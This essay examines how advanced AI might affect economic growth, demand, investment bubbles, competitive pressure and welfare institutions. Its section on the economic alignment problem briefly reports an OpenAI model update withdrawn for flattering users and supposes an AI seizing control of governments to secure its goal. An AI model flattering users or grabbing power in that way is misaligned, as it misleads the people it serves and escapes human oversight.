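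In all of these models, tasks that machines can't do are bottlenecks, which limit output and keep the people who can do them valuable. Decades of 15 percent growth would probably mean few such tasks were left. Growth of 4 or 5 percent is easier to reconcile with widespread employment, because people would still be doing much of the essential work.

Slower growth would not always be easier on workers, though. In the extreme scenario, compensating cognitive workers for their lost income would take a little over a third of the extra GDP. Korinek and colleagues also modelled a less productive AI that replaced workers to almost the same extent while new capital was scarce. In that case, GDP was only 7.2 percent higher than without AI, total labour income fell, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the extra GDP.

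## Whether demand and finance would hold in an automated economy

Forecasts of fast growth usually assume that someone will buy what the machines produce. Wages pay for most consumer spending today, so if wages collapse, firms may be unable to sell everything they could make. Investors are also paying for data centres now in the hope of profits later, and such a boom can fail even if the technology works.

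### A model in which spending collapses

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment that belongs to 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do both jobs, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so the rest of the capacity goes unused.

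Imas then builds a model on the same idea. People spend some money whatever their income, which Imas calls baseline consumption. Beyond that, workers spend 90 percent of any extra income, while owners spend only 20 percent, because they already have most of what they want. Firms produce only what people buy, so:

output = baseline consumption / (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

At the start, workers receive 60 percent of income. On average, people spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 of any extra income. With baseline consumption of 38, output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100.

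AI then cuts the labour share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. Most income now goes to owners, so the average share of income that people spend falls to 0.235. Lower prices lead people to buy more, but their wants are limited, so baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40. Output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than 100.

Output would stay at 100 if baseline consumption rose to 76.5, about twice its original level. With baseline consumption at 40, output would stay at 100 only if owners spent 58 percent of their extra income instead of 20 percent.

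The model has no investment, so the owners' unspent income creates no demand. Imas left out investment to isolate the effect of moving income from workers to owners, but this is the model's least realistic assumption.

### Investment and the floor under interest rates

Savings can pay for new machines, and a firm that buys a machine creates demand just as a family does when it buys a car. Lower interest rates normally help match saving with investment, but a central bank can't push them far below zero, because savers would hold cash instead. If people still want to save more than firms want to invest, output and incomes fall until people save only as much as firms invest.

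Imas's second version includes this floor. Firms initially invest 15 percent of output, which implies baseline consumption of 23 if output is still 100. When the labour share falls to 5 percent, output can stay at 100 only if investment rises above 50 percent of output, which Imas considers unrealistic. If firms keep investing 15 percent of what they sell, output settles at 23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37. The capital stock shrinks in proportion because firms with fewer customers don't replace all their old machines.

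The same numbers show what smaller falls in the labour share would require:

| Labour share | Baseline consumption needed, without investment | Investment needed, with baseline consumption of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 38 | 15 |
| 56 percent | 40.8 | 17.8 |
| 45 percent | 48.5 | 25.5 |
| 5 percent | 76.5 | 53.5 |

The two middle rows are close to the labour shares in Korinek and colleagues' substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030.

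### How likely a contraction is

Imas thinks output would probably not fall, because change will be gradual, people will find new things to want, owners will invest in new markets, and governments will step in.

Gradual change helps much less in the version without investment. If baseline consumption rises only to 40, output falls as soon as the labour share drops below 57 percent. In the version with investment, firms could prevent a contraction even at a labour share of 45 percent by investing about a quarter of output, which is less than many fast-growing countries have invested. Using all of the new capacity would be harder. In the extreme scenario the economy can produce about 32 percent more, and investment would have to reach roughly 31 percent of output for firms to sell it all. A shortage of demand is therefore more likely to make growth disappointing than negative, which is also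 Imas's view.

New wants can sustain demand only if the people who have them can pay. People in 1900 did not want air conditioning or video games, and Imas suggests that AI companions or longer lives could attract spending in future. If workers have lost their wages, that spending would have to come from owners of capital or from people whom the government supports.

Investment could be high if machines can build more machines. In the example of 15 percent growth from self-reproducing machines, owners reinvested half of all output, about as much as Imas's model requires. So an economy that could produce explosive growth could also generate enough demand for it, if owners want to keep expanding. They might stop if they saw no eventual use for the output, but they could also build rockets, laboratories or larger AI systems, none of which needs a mass market.

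Governments can act quickly when incomes collapse. In 2020 the US government sent out so much money that Americans' total disposable income rose while output fell. An automated economy would need much larger transfers, and they would have to be permanent. In the version without investment, the government would have to move about 52 percent of national income from owners to workers to keep output at 100. Imas prefers to give everyone a stake in a national wealth fund. Political support for either policy might come too late, as it did when Italy raised taxes during a recession.

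Even if output kept growing, workers could lose most of their income, so Imas warns against looking for the damage in the GDP figures.

### When low wages reduce saving

*Robots Are Us*, a 2015 paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, models an economy in which people save too little, whereas in Imas's model they save too much.

As Imas explains, people in this model work when young and live off their savings when old. Some write code, which firms combine with machines to make goods. Others provide personal services, which nobody can automate. A technical advance then makes code last longer:

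1. Firms want more code because it will stay useful. Programmers' wages rise, people save more, and the economy grows.
2. Old code accumulates until firms need few new programmers.
3. Programmers move into services, where their arrival lowers everyone's pay.
4. Young workers earn less, so they save less. The next generation has fewer machines to work with, which lowers wages again.

In one simulation, young people save a fifth of their pay, and the share of code that survives from one generation to the next rises from zero to 70 percent. National income first rises 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. The capital stock ends up 65 percent smaller and wages 25 percent lower. If young people save 85 percent of their pay instead, later generations are permanently better off.

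The decline depends on the model's assumption about who saves. Old people own the capital and spend all of it before they die, so only wages can pay for new machines. In reality, rich people save a large part of their income and leave fortunes to their children. Each period in the model also lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments and pension funds time to notice that capital is shrinking.

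In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) study "breakaway", the point at which automation can continue without workers' savings. Suppose further automation requires investment of 18 a year. If owners receive 40 a year and save 30 percent of it, they provide 12, and workers have to provide the other 6. Once owners receive 60, their savings at the same rate cover the full 18.

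Automation moves income towards owners, so it can bring breakaway closer even if total output falls slightly. But rapid automation before breakaway could undermine itself, because workers would lose income that still helped to pay for the machines. Edhan and Hellman therefore identify a stage at which the problem in *Robots Are Us* could arise and a way out of it. The way out doesn't protect workers, because total pay can shrink after breakaway as jobs disappear, although people who still have jobs may earn more than before.

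Rich owners' habit of saving makes a shortage of capital less likely than a shortage of customers.

### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms may go ahead with mass layoffs even if these would ruin their own market.

In dollars, their illustrative values could describe an industry of seven equal firms where a worker costs $1,000 a week and AI can do the same job for $300. A laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay, from other work or from benefits, and would have spent half of the missing $700 on the industry's products. Each layoff therefore costs the industry $350 a week in sales. The firm that makes the layoff saves $700 and loses $50 of its own sales, while its six rivals together lose the other $300.

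The cost of fitting AI into a job ranges from nothing for the easiest jobs to $1,000 a week for the hardest. Each firm automates until this cost reaches $650, so it automates 65 percent of its jobs and gains about $16 a week per job compared with no automation. The firms' combined profits would be highest if each automated 35 percent, when each would gain about $61 a week per job. A firm that knows this still automates 65 percent, because if it held back alone, it would still lose sales when its rivals laid people off.

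If AI cost $700 instead of $300, each firm would still automate a quarter of its jobs, but they would all end up worse off than if none had automated. This worst case disappears as AI gets cheaper, because the saving from automating eventually exceeds any possible loss of sales.

A monopolist would not have this problem, since it would bear the whole loss of sales. More competition makes the problem worse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated job, $300 in this example, would fully correct the firms' incentives. A basic income would support workers but would not change what a firm gains from one more layoff.

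The logic is sound, but two assumptions limit what it shows about a whole economy. Firms in the basic model produce the same amount whether people or machines do the work, so weaker demand lowers prices rather than output. Owners also spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half of what they saved by automating each job, the firms would no longer automate too much. A central bank could offset part of the lost spending by cutting interest rates, unless they were already at the floor.

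Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a weakness in how markets work and do not claim that it describes the present. Falling profits in industries with mass layoffs would be a clear sign of it. They acknowledge that this would take more job displacement than has happened so far.

### How much growth the AI boom has brought

American output grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate. Business investment grew at 12.7 percent and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent, Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*.

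Estimates of AI's contribution vary widely:

- PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) gives the figure in its title.
- EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports an estimate by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo.
- Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

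Much of the disagreement is about imports. GDP counts only domestic production, so if an American company buys $100 million of servers and $90 million worth come from abroad, GDP rises by only $10 million. Econbrowser's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which takes place in America. AI investment therefore probably adds to GDP directly, but by much less than the amount spent on equipment.

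The indirect contribution may be larger. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8 percent rate in the third quarter, although hourly pay was rising more slowly than prices. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes this growth to rising share prices, which the AI boom has pushed up. Morgan Stanley's chief US economist also thinks AI money mostly supports richer households.

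AI investment also has drawbacks for the rest of the economy. Baker notes that builders in some areas can't find workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds has risen by about one percentage point in the past year, and many analysts blame AI spending for most of the rise, though Baker is not sure they are right.

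### Who pays for it

The largest technology companies at first paid for most of their data centres out of profits. In 2025 some, including Meta and Oracle, also began to borrow tens of billions of dollars. AI developers, which spend heavily before they earn much, depend more on selling shares. *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to raise about $64 billion in November, nearly twice what all American companies that went public in the previous quarter raised combined. Morgan Stanley expects the biggest data-centre companies to invest $1.6 trillion in 2027.

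Some AI spending is circular. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares. Such investments give AI developers money to spend on computing, which supports demand for the investor's chips. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) proposes testing whether the risk of a bubble is greater when companies justify AI spending by demand from other companies that themselves rely on AI spending. Nobody has yet established how much of the demand for AI depends on circular spending. It can be harmless if paying customers outside the circle eventually cover the costs, but it can make demand look stronger than it is.

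### What hiring shows

American employers added an average of 48,000 jobs a month in the year to September 2026. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, whom Lichtenberg quotes, calculates that two years of 2.3 percent growth should have produced about 155,000 a month. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows erratic monthly figures since then, with revised gains of 3,000 in September and 144,000 in October before the loss of 6,000 in November.

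Most of the evidence suggests that this is not the start of the collapse in Imas's model. A shortage of customers should bring weak spending, low inflation and falling interest rates. Instead, consumer spending is growing quickly and inflation is 3.7 percent. According to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026), economists expected the central bank to raise interest rates even after the November job losses.

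A shortage of workers explains more. Kelly mainly blames the sharp fall in immigration, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force shrank by a million in a year. Employers are hiring so few people that young jobseekers struggle to find a first job. An economist quoted by Rainey was therefore too cheerful in calling the jobs report "awesomely strong" because most people who want to work already have jobs. AI may partly explain the weak hiring, but AI investment also helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

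### Actual growth and expected growth

A pension scheme that depends on actual growth fails when output is flat. Much of the AI boom depends instead on expected growth, so it can fail even while the economy is growing, if growth is slower than expected.

Share prices show why. If a company's profits will grow at a constant rate forever, a simple formula for its value is:

value = next year's profit / (return that investors require − expected growth of profits)

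Suppose a company will earn $3 billion next year, investors require a return of 8 percent, and they expect its profits to grow 5 percent a year. The company is worth $100 billion. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4 percent, it is worth $75 billion, a quarter less, even though they still expect its profits to grow faster than most economies do.

An economy growing 5 percent a year could therefore have a financial crisis if investors had paid prices that assumed 15 percent growth. If nobody had expected growth, an economy could avoid a crisis without it. The danger is greatest when people have borrowed against the growth they expected, as in Minsky's debt cycle.

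### What a boom can leave behind

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes how a boom could make a country permanently richer even if share prices are too high.

In Caballero's model, the economy can settle with either a little AI capital or a lot. If it starts with a little, sensible investors won't build more, because the returns don't justify it. But if investors become too optimistic, share prices rise and firms build more data centres. The new capital shifts income towards capital owners, who save much of it, and their extra saving eventually lowers interest rates enough to make a large stock of capital worth keeping.

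The outcome then depends on when investors notice their mistake. If they notice early, investment stops and the economy returns to where it began. If they notice late, share prices fall but the capital remains, and workers end up with higher wages, though a smaller share of income, because they also have more ordinary equipment to work with.

Caballero and Imas both assume that rich owners save a lot. In Caballero's model the extra saving always finances capital, but in Imas's it may go unused. Caballero's model is more convincing while interest rates are well above zero, as they are now.

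In Caballero's model, workers own no shares and nobody borrows from a bank, so the losses fall on the capitalists who made the mistake. In reality, pension funds own shares in AI companies, and lenders have financed some of the data centres. AI chips also become obsolete within a few years, so less of the investment would still be usable after a long slump than if the boom had been in railways, although the buildings and power lines would last.

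### Official warnings and the path of a crash

In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market fall had increased and that AI companies' share prices looked particularly stretched. That month, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva compared share valuations with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. According to Marcuard Family Office's *AI as a Macro Force*, the BIS models the AI boom as a race in which the winner takes most of the market, and estimates that investment may be about 1.5 to 3 times the level that would be best for society. Each company can still be acting sensibly, since coming second might be worth very little.

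These warnings are about risk and don't predict when prices will fall. If prices did fall, the damage would reach the rest of the economy in several ways.

Lenders would lose money when data centres earned less than their owners had expected. Suppose a company borrows $7 billion towards a $10 billion data centre and owes its lenders $1 billion a year for ten years. It expects to earn $1.5 billion a year. If demand for AI grows more slowly than expected and the company earns only $0.9 billion a year, it can't make its payments, even though the AI industry is still growing. The lenders can take over the building, but its chips lose value every month. The lenders would then have less to lend, including to firms outside the AI industry.

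If share prices fell, households would feel poorer and cut their spending. The cut is often estimated at around 3 cents a year for each dollar of share wealth lost. At that rate, a $10 trillion fall would reduce yearly spending by about $300 billion, or roughly 1 percent of American GDP. Much of the recent growth in consumption has come from people who own shares, so little other growth in spending would offset the cut.

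Governments would lose tax revenue, partly because people would make less taxable profit from selling shares. After the internet boom ended, American tax revenue from capital gains fell from about $127 billion in 2000 to about $49 billion in 2002. Income tax from well-paid technology workers would also fall, while more people would claim unemployment benefits. A government that responded by cutting its spending would make the slump worse, as happens in Jackson and Victor's model.

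Some of the direct loss would fall on other countries. If American companies stopped buying servers, imports would drop almost as much as investment, and Asian chip makers would lose many sales. Builders and borrowers who now compete with data centres would also find workers and loans more easily.

The timing of a crash matters for workers too. If asset prices fell in the next year or two, wages would still support most consumer spending, and the central bank would have room to cut interest rates. If the crash came after AI had moved most income to owners, spending would depend on the people whose wealth had just fallen, and interest rates might already be close to their floor. The contraction in Imas's model would then be much more plausible.

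## Whether competition forces firms and states to pursue growth

The companies paying for data centres could reduce the risk of a crash by investing more slowly, but a company that slows down may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Critics of capitalism have long argued that competition forces every firm to "grow or die". Since bank lending and interest don't require growth by themselves, this is the most serious remaining argument that private markets have a growth imperative. Governments may face similar pressure from rival states.

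### Why a firm may have to expand

Suppose ten firms each make 100,000 chairs a year at a cost of $48 per chair and sell them for $50 each. Each firm earns $200,000 a year, which its owners spend. The firms compete, but they can go on like this for decades without expanding.

An engineering company then offers a machine that costs $1 million a year and cuts all other costs to $35 a chair. One firm buys it, doubles its output and lowers its price to $44. The other nine have to match that price or lose their customers.

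| Choice once the price is $44 | Chairs per year | Cost per chair | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old method | 100,000 | $48 | −$400,000 |
| Buy the machine, same output | 100,000 | $45 | −$100,000 |
| Buy the machine, double output | 200,000 | $40 | $800,000 |

A firm that buys the machine without expanding still loses money, because it spreads the cost over too few chairs. Each firm therefore has to grow to survive. But if customers still want only a million chairs, five firms will survive at twice their old size, and the industry will not have grown. Customers save $6 million a year, and if they spend it on things that the displaced workers now produce, the whole economy grows. If nobody hires those workers, unemployment rises instead.

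### Technology as the strongest candidate

Richters and Siemoneit reviewed five proposed sources of a growth imperative: money and interest, profit and competition, technology, the needs of the state, and people's desire for more. They conclude that only technology and the state's need for jobs compel growth, and that the need for jobs results largely from technology.

Richters and Siemoneit think the word "profit" has confused the debate about competition. Accounting profit is revenue minus costs such as wages, materials and interest. Economic profit is what remains after the owners have also received fair pay for their work and a normal return on their money. The chair makers' $200,000 might only cover that pay and return. Their economic profit would then be zero, but they could still stay in business. Richters and Siemoneit cite the ecological economist Philip Lawn, who says that the law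 of survival is "profit or die" rather than "grow or die". New technology means that firms have to grow to survive, because those that don't invest in it lose their profits.

They also reject a mathematical model by Gordon and Rosenthal in which firms that don't grow are certain to go bankrupt eventually. Profits in the model fluctuate sharply, and the owners never respond to a bad year by spending or investing less, as real owners can.

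According to Richters and Siemoneit, firms innovate mainly by replacing expensive workers with machines and cheap energy. They cite research that attributes most of what economists call technical progress to energy, but acknowledge that economists still disagree about whether energy use causes growth or follows from it. The argument about firms doesn't depend on the answer, since any cheaper method would put the same pressure on the chair makers.

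Richters and Siemoneit conclude that states depend on full employment rather than on growth itself, because unemployment strains public finances. To them, however, only growth seems able to provide full employment. Governments therefore subsidise innovation, which can make the problem worse. The chair machine is a new product that creates jobs at the company that makes it, but it destroys jobs at the firms that buy it.

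This last step, from jobs to growth, is the weakest. Shorter hours or more jobs in care could also keep people employed, although Richters and Siemoneit doubt that sharing out the work would be enough. They have shown why a firm may have to expand, but a country has to grow only if it has no other way to keep people in work.

### Rivalry between states

A slow-growing state may also lose power to its rivals, which is why Mill did not want a country to fall far behind its neighbours. In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called growth in production the "battering ram" that would smash capitalism. Richters and Siemoneit cite historical research showing that Western governments also saw the contest as "expand-or-die".

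How much pressure this creates depends on the difference in growth rates. Suppose two rivals have equally large economies and each spends 3 percent of GDP on defence. If one grows 3 percent a year and the other doesn't grow, the country without growth will have to spend 6 percent of GDP after 24 years to match its rival. If the rival grows 15 percent a year instead, it will have to spend 6 percent after five years and 12 percent after ten.

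At ordinary growth rates, a rich country with allies can grow more slowly than its rivals and remain secure. Japan and Italy did so through three decades of slow growth, though both relied on American protection. A boom caused by AI would give countries much less time to adapt. Since power depends on relative size, rivals that slowed down together would be about as secure as before, but each would worry that the others might cheat.

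### Whether growth fades once people have enough

Many economists deny that a market economy has to grow. In 2008 *Harper's Magazine* quoted Robert Solow, whose 1956 model became the standard theory of growth, as saying that nothing intrinsic to the system prevents it from existing "happily in a stationary state".

In Solow's model, people invest a fixed share of output, and each extra machine adds less output than the one before. If they invest 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, growth stops once capital is worth four times yearly output, because replacing old machines then takes all the investment (4 × 5 percent = 20 percent). After that, with a constant workforce, only better technology can make the economy grow. The model treats technology as given, so it can't show whether competition forces firms to improve it.

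Solow did think that competition pushes firms to adopt better methods. He told McKinsey Quarterly that international trade gives managers "a little fright", and that this fright is an important motivation. He added that the best methods may require a larger scale than the French market could support, much as the chair machine pays for itself only if a firm expands.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Does Capitalism Require Endless Growth?* argues that growth will fade once the population is stable and everyone has a standard of living they find satisfactory. People will then use higher productivity to work less. They will still save for retirement, even if the average return is zero, and their savings will pay to replace old machines. If too few people invest, capital will become scarce and its return will rise until investment recovers.

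As evidence, the essay reports that growth in GDP per person in OECD countries, most of which are rich, fell from about 3 percent a year in 1961–1985 to about half that in 1986–2014. Growth in household consumption per person fell from about 3 percent a year in the 1970s to about 1 percent after 2000. But consumption that is still growing has not reached a limit, and its growth could have slowed because innovation became harder or because poorer households' incomes stagnated. Between 1999 and 2013, hours per worker in Scandinavia, Britain and the United States fell only 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year while real wages rose about 1.3 percent, so people were taking most of the gains as income rather than free time.

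Even if people had enough, firms would still try to cut costs. The chair machine would drive half the firms out of business whether or not anyone wanted more chairs. The Breakthrough Institute's stable outcome therefore requires working hours to fall as fast as productivity rises, and its essay assumes that workers can freely choose their hours. In practice, employers usually set hours and may prefer to employ fewer people.

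### Compromises that need growth

Driouich and Kallis, in *Sustaining power through economic growth* (2025), explain growth dependence in terms of power. They use régulation theory, a school of political economy from the 1970s that tries to explain how capitalism survives its conflicts. In this theory, groups with opposing interests temporarily settle their conflicts through compromises such as wage agreements and pension rules. Each compromise reflects how much power the groups had when they made it. A compromise depends on growth if it would break down without growth.

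Driouich and Kallis's main example is the bargain between employers and workers after the Second World War. Workers accepted strict control over their work in return for wages that rose with productivity and prices. From the late 1960s, productivity growth slowed. Employers could no longer pay the promised increases without losing profit or raising prices, so profits fell and inflation rose. Governments later weakened unions and stopped linking wages to prices, which restored profits without rapid growth. Driouich and Kallis consider the new arrangement less dependent on growth, so an economy can reduce that dependence at its workers' expense.

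They also expect an industry with a few large firms and patient lenders to cope better with zero growth, because such firms have extra profits to give up when sales fall, while firms in fiercely competitive markets do not. But customers pay more when a few firms dominate, and Aghion and Howitt warn that dominant firms keep out new innovators.

Driouich and Kallis argue that keeping markets competitive without growth would require shorter working hours, protection from foreign firms with lower labour costs, and limits on moving capital abroad. The need for such controls may be the most serious practical obstacle, because few countries could impose them alone without losing trade and investment.

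Driouich and Kallis still believe that capitalism can't last without growth. They argue that firms can't raise prices or cut costs forever, so they must eventually sell more. But as the chair makers show, some firms can sell more while others close. Driouich and Kallis also accept that a capitalist country might postpone the crisis for a very long time, which makes their claim almost impossible to refute. Their account of particular compromises is more useful because it shows that people can renegotiate some arrangements that depend on growth.

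### The economic alignment problem

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making AI systems behave as people intend. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that it is partly a problem with the economy. Their case has three premises:

1. Companies that seek growth and profit race one another at the expense of safety.
2. AI systems take on the aims of the economy that produces them.
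3. AI would be much less dangerous in an economy whose goal was enough for everyone within environmental limits.

The evidence for a race is strong. Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared one in December 2025 after Google released a powerful new model. The planned spending on data centres is further evidence.

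Companies could race even in an economy that wasn't growing, because the winner could take customers from existing firms. States can race without seeking profit, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they competed to build nuclear weapons through government programmes. Ending the pursuit of growth would remove one motive for racing but leave others, such as fear of a rival's power.

### Whether a company's aims become its model's aims

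Developers first train a language model to predict text, then reward answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks, such as whether a computer program runs. Neither GDP nor the company's profit appears in these calculations. O'Neill and colleagues write that developers in a growth-oriented economy would be training AI "to pursue exponential growth as a goal", but companies don't train language models this way.

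Commercial pressure can still make a model's answers worse even when nobody trains it to make money, because the company chooses what to reward and may reward answers that please customers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said that its changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

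Competition can also lead companies to cut testing short, and a business can instruct an AI agent to maximise profit. Both are more plausible dangers than AI absorbing an economy's goals as a whole.

O'Neill and colleagues want AI to aim for "satisficing", meeting several minimum standards at once without pursuing any one goal to the extreme. They suggest using the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram in which people's basic needs form the inner edge and environmental limits the outer edge. They contrast this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

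Modest goals would rule out some disasters, but they would not by themselves solve the technical problem of making AI safe. An AI tasked with keeping everyone inside the Doughnut might take control of governments to raise its chance of success from 99 to 99.9 percent. Its developers would also have to instil the goal with today's imperfect training methods. A post-growth economy might still make AI safer by giving developers more time to test it.

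### Ownership, resource caps and a global commons

O'Neill and colleagues propose turning the main AI companies into not-for-profit bodies with collective ownership. OpenAI's history shows how difficult this is while companies are racing to develop AI. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 but created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider the public interest as well as profit. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's board but held only about 26 percent of its shares.

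They also suggest that governments could take over AI development, nationally or through an international laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre. In support, they quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who thinks it "insane" to let a startup develop superintelligence. But Aschenbrenner wanted a government project largely to keep the United States ahead of China. National ownership could therefore replace a race between companies with a race between states. An international laboratory would avoid this only if the leading countries joined and stopped their own projects.

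Another proposal is to cap data centres' energy use, or to limit computing directly through "compute budgets". An energy cap would slow AI without stopping it. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubles about every 23 months. At that rate, computing power could grow almost 40-fold in ten years without using any more energy. That is still far slower than between 2010 and 2024, when the computing power behind leading AI models doubled about every five months.

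Richters and Siemoneit favour resource limits for the whole economy, because cheap energy makes it profitable to replace workers. Such limits might do little to restrain AI. Suppose an AI system uses 10 cents of electricity to do office work that would take a person an hour and cost $40. Its owner could outbid most other users of electricity, so households and factories would have to cut back first. A cap meant to slow AI would have to apply to AI specifically.

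Finally, O'Neill and colleagues want the world to govern AI as a commons, with rules from many overlapping bodies rather than one central authority. They draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. Ostrom found that sharing arrangements lasted longer where people could tell who had the right to use a resource and could catch rule-breakers. Large data centres are fairly easy to monitor because they are visible and use so much power. AI models are much harder to control, because once a developer publishes a model, anyone with enough computing power can copy and alter it.

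### If one country leaves the race

The American and Chinese governments both say they want to lead in AI. China's 2017 plan for AI set a goal of world leadership by 2030, and the American government called its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race*. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, only four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1. If the leader stopped, rivals that close behind could soon overtake it.

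Whether leaving the AI race would reduce the danger depends on how the rival responds. Suppose that a leading country rushing to develop AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Dropping out would raise the risk to 15 percent if its less careful rival kept rushing, but lower it to 8 percent if the rival slowed down. Nobody knows the real figures, so neither side of the debate over leaving can be confident.

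Leaving would probably slow the rival somewhat, because companies that are behind copy the leaders' methods and train their models on answers from the leaders' models. A joint slowdown would be safer than one side leaving by itself, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

Restricting advanced chips is one way to control AI, since very few companies can make them. The United States restricted their export to China in October 2022. In December 2025, however, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 percent of the revenue. Supporters hoped that this would keep China dependent on American technology. The decision also fits O'Neill and colleagues' view that commercial interests hinder efforts to control AI, and it suggests that governments don't always treat winning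 the AI race as their top priority.

### Slowing AI without giving up growth

A country could slow AI and still grow, since rich economies were growing long before they had it. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 5 percent a year, and a government delays this by five years. The economy still grows 2 percent a year during the delay. Afterwards it stays about 13.5 percent smaller than it would have been, or roughly three years behind. That is a substantial loss, but it is far from zero growth. Someone can therefore support a pause in AI development and oppose degrowth without contradiction.

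A permanent ban on some kinds of AI would give up more growth. O'Neill and colleagues prefer "tool AI", which helps people with specific problems, to agents that make decisions on their own. Tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, could still speed up research. But the fastest growth in economists' models comes from machines that replace workers, and many of those machines would have to act without constant supervision. A country that allowed only tools would probably lose most of this potential growth, while a rival that allowed agents might grow much faster.

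Rivalry is therefore a serious obstacle for a firm or state that wants to choose slower growth or slower AI alone. It is a much smaller obstacle to making institutions independent of growth, because a pension scheme that can survive zero growth doesn't stop the economy from growing.

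## Institutions that would work at any growth rate

An institution that works at any growth rate must balance its costs and revenue whether output is flat or booming. Post-growth writers want welfare systems that could survive zero growth, while economists who study AI want ones that could survive a fall in wages. Both groups propose much the same reforms. The 15 percent test is especially hard to pass in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent and about 12 percent of workers are unemployed.

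### A universal basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the government to every resident, whether or not they work. Suppose each person receives 10 percent of GDP per person, which is $9,000 a year in a country that produces $90,000 per person. The scheme costs 10 percent of GDP at any growth rate, because total payments rise and fall with GDP.

If the payment rose only with prices, as American retirees' Social Security benefits do, it would be worth 8.2 percent of GDP per person after ten years of 2 percent annual growth, and 2.5 percent after ten years of 15 percent annual growth. A country that expects a boom should therefore link the payment to average income from the start.

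Funding a UBI is harder. The UBI works at any growth rate only if the taxes that pay for it do too. A tax on wages alone would have to take 16.7 percent of all pay when the labour share is 60 percent, and 22 percent when it is 45 percent. At a labour share of 5 percent, as in Imas's model of collapsing demand, the tax would have to take twice as much as workers earn.

### A job guarantee

Under a job guarantee, the government offers a job at a set wage to anyone who wants one, usually in care, conservation or public works. Spending on it rises automatically in a slump. If 5 percent of workers take these jobs at half the average wage, their wages come to about 1.5 percent of GDP, before equipment and supervision. A government can start such a scheme quickly. In 2002, Argentina enrolled about two million people in a work programme within roughly a year of its financial collapse.

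Zero growth would strain a job guarantee because of the productivity trap. If productivity grew 1.5 percent a year and working hours stayed the same, 14 of every 100 workers would need guaranteed jobs after ten years, and hiring them all would cost about 4 percent of GDP. After twenty years, 26 of every 100 would need them, at a cost of nearly 8 percent of GDP. The cost would keep rising unless working hours were cut.

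In the 15 percent scenario, a job guarantee that hired every unemployed worker would cost under 3 percent of GDP, but finding useful work for them would be difficult if machines could do most work more cheaply. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) cites research which found that tying benefits to work makes sense only if work has advantages that people overlook, such as social contact or political stability. Otherwise, people are better off choosing for themselves whether to work. A job guarantee therefore looks more useful while displaced workers are waiting for new jobs than after full automation.

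### Public services that are free at use

A government can also provide health care, education or transport directly, which protects people from rising prices in a way that cash doesn't. If an hour of care costs $30, a UBI of $9,000 buys 300 hours. If carers' pay then doubles because the rest of the economy has become more productive, the same UBI buys only 150 hours. When the government promises the care itself, the government bears the extra cost.

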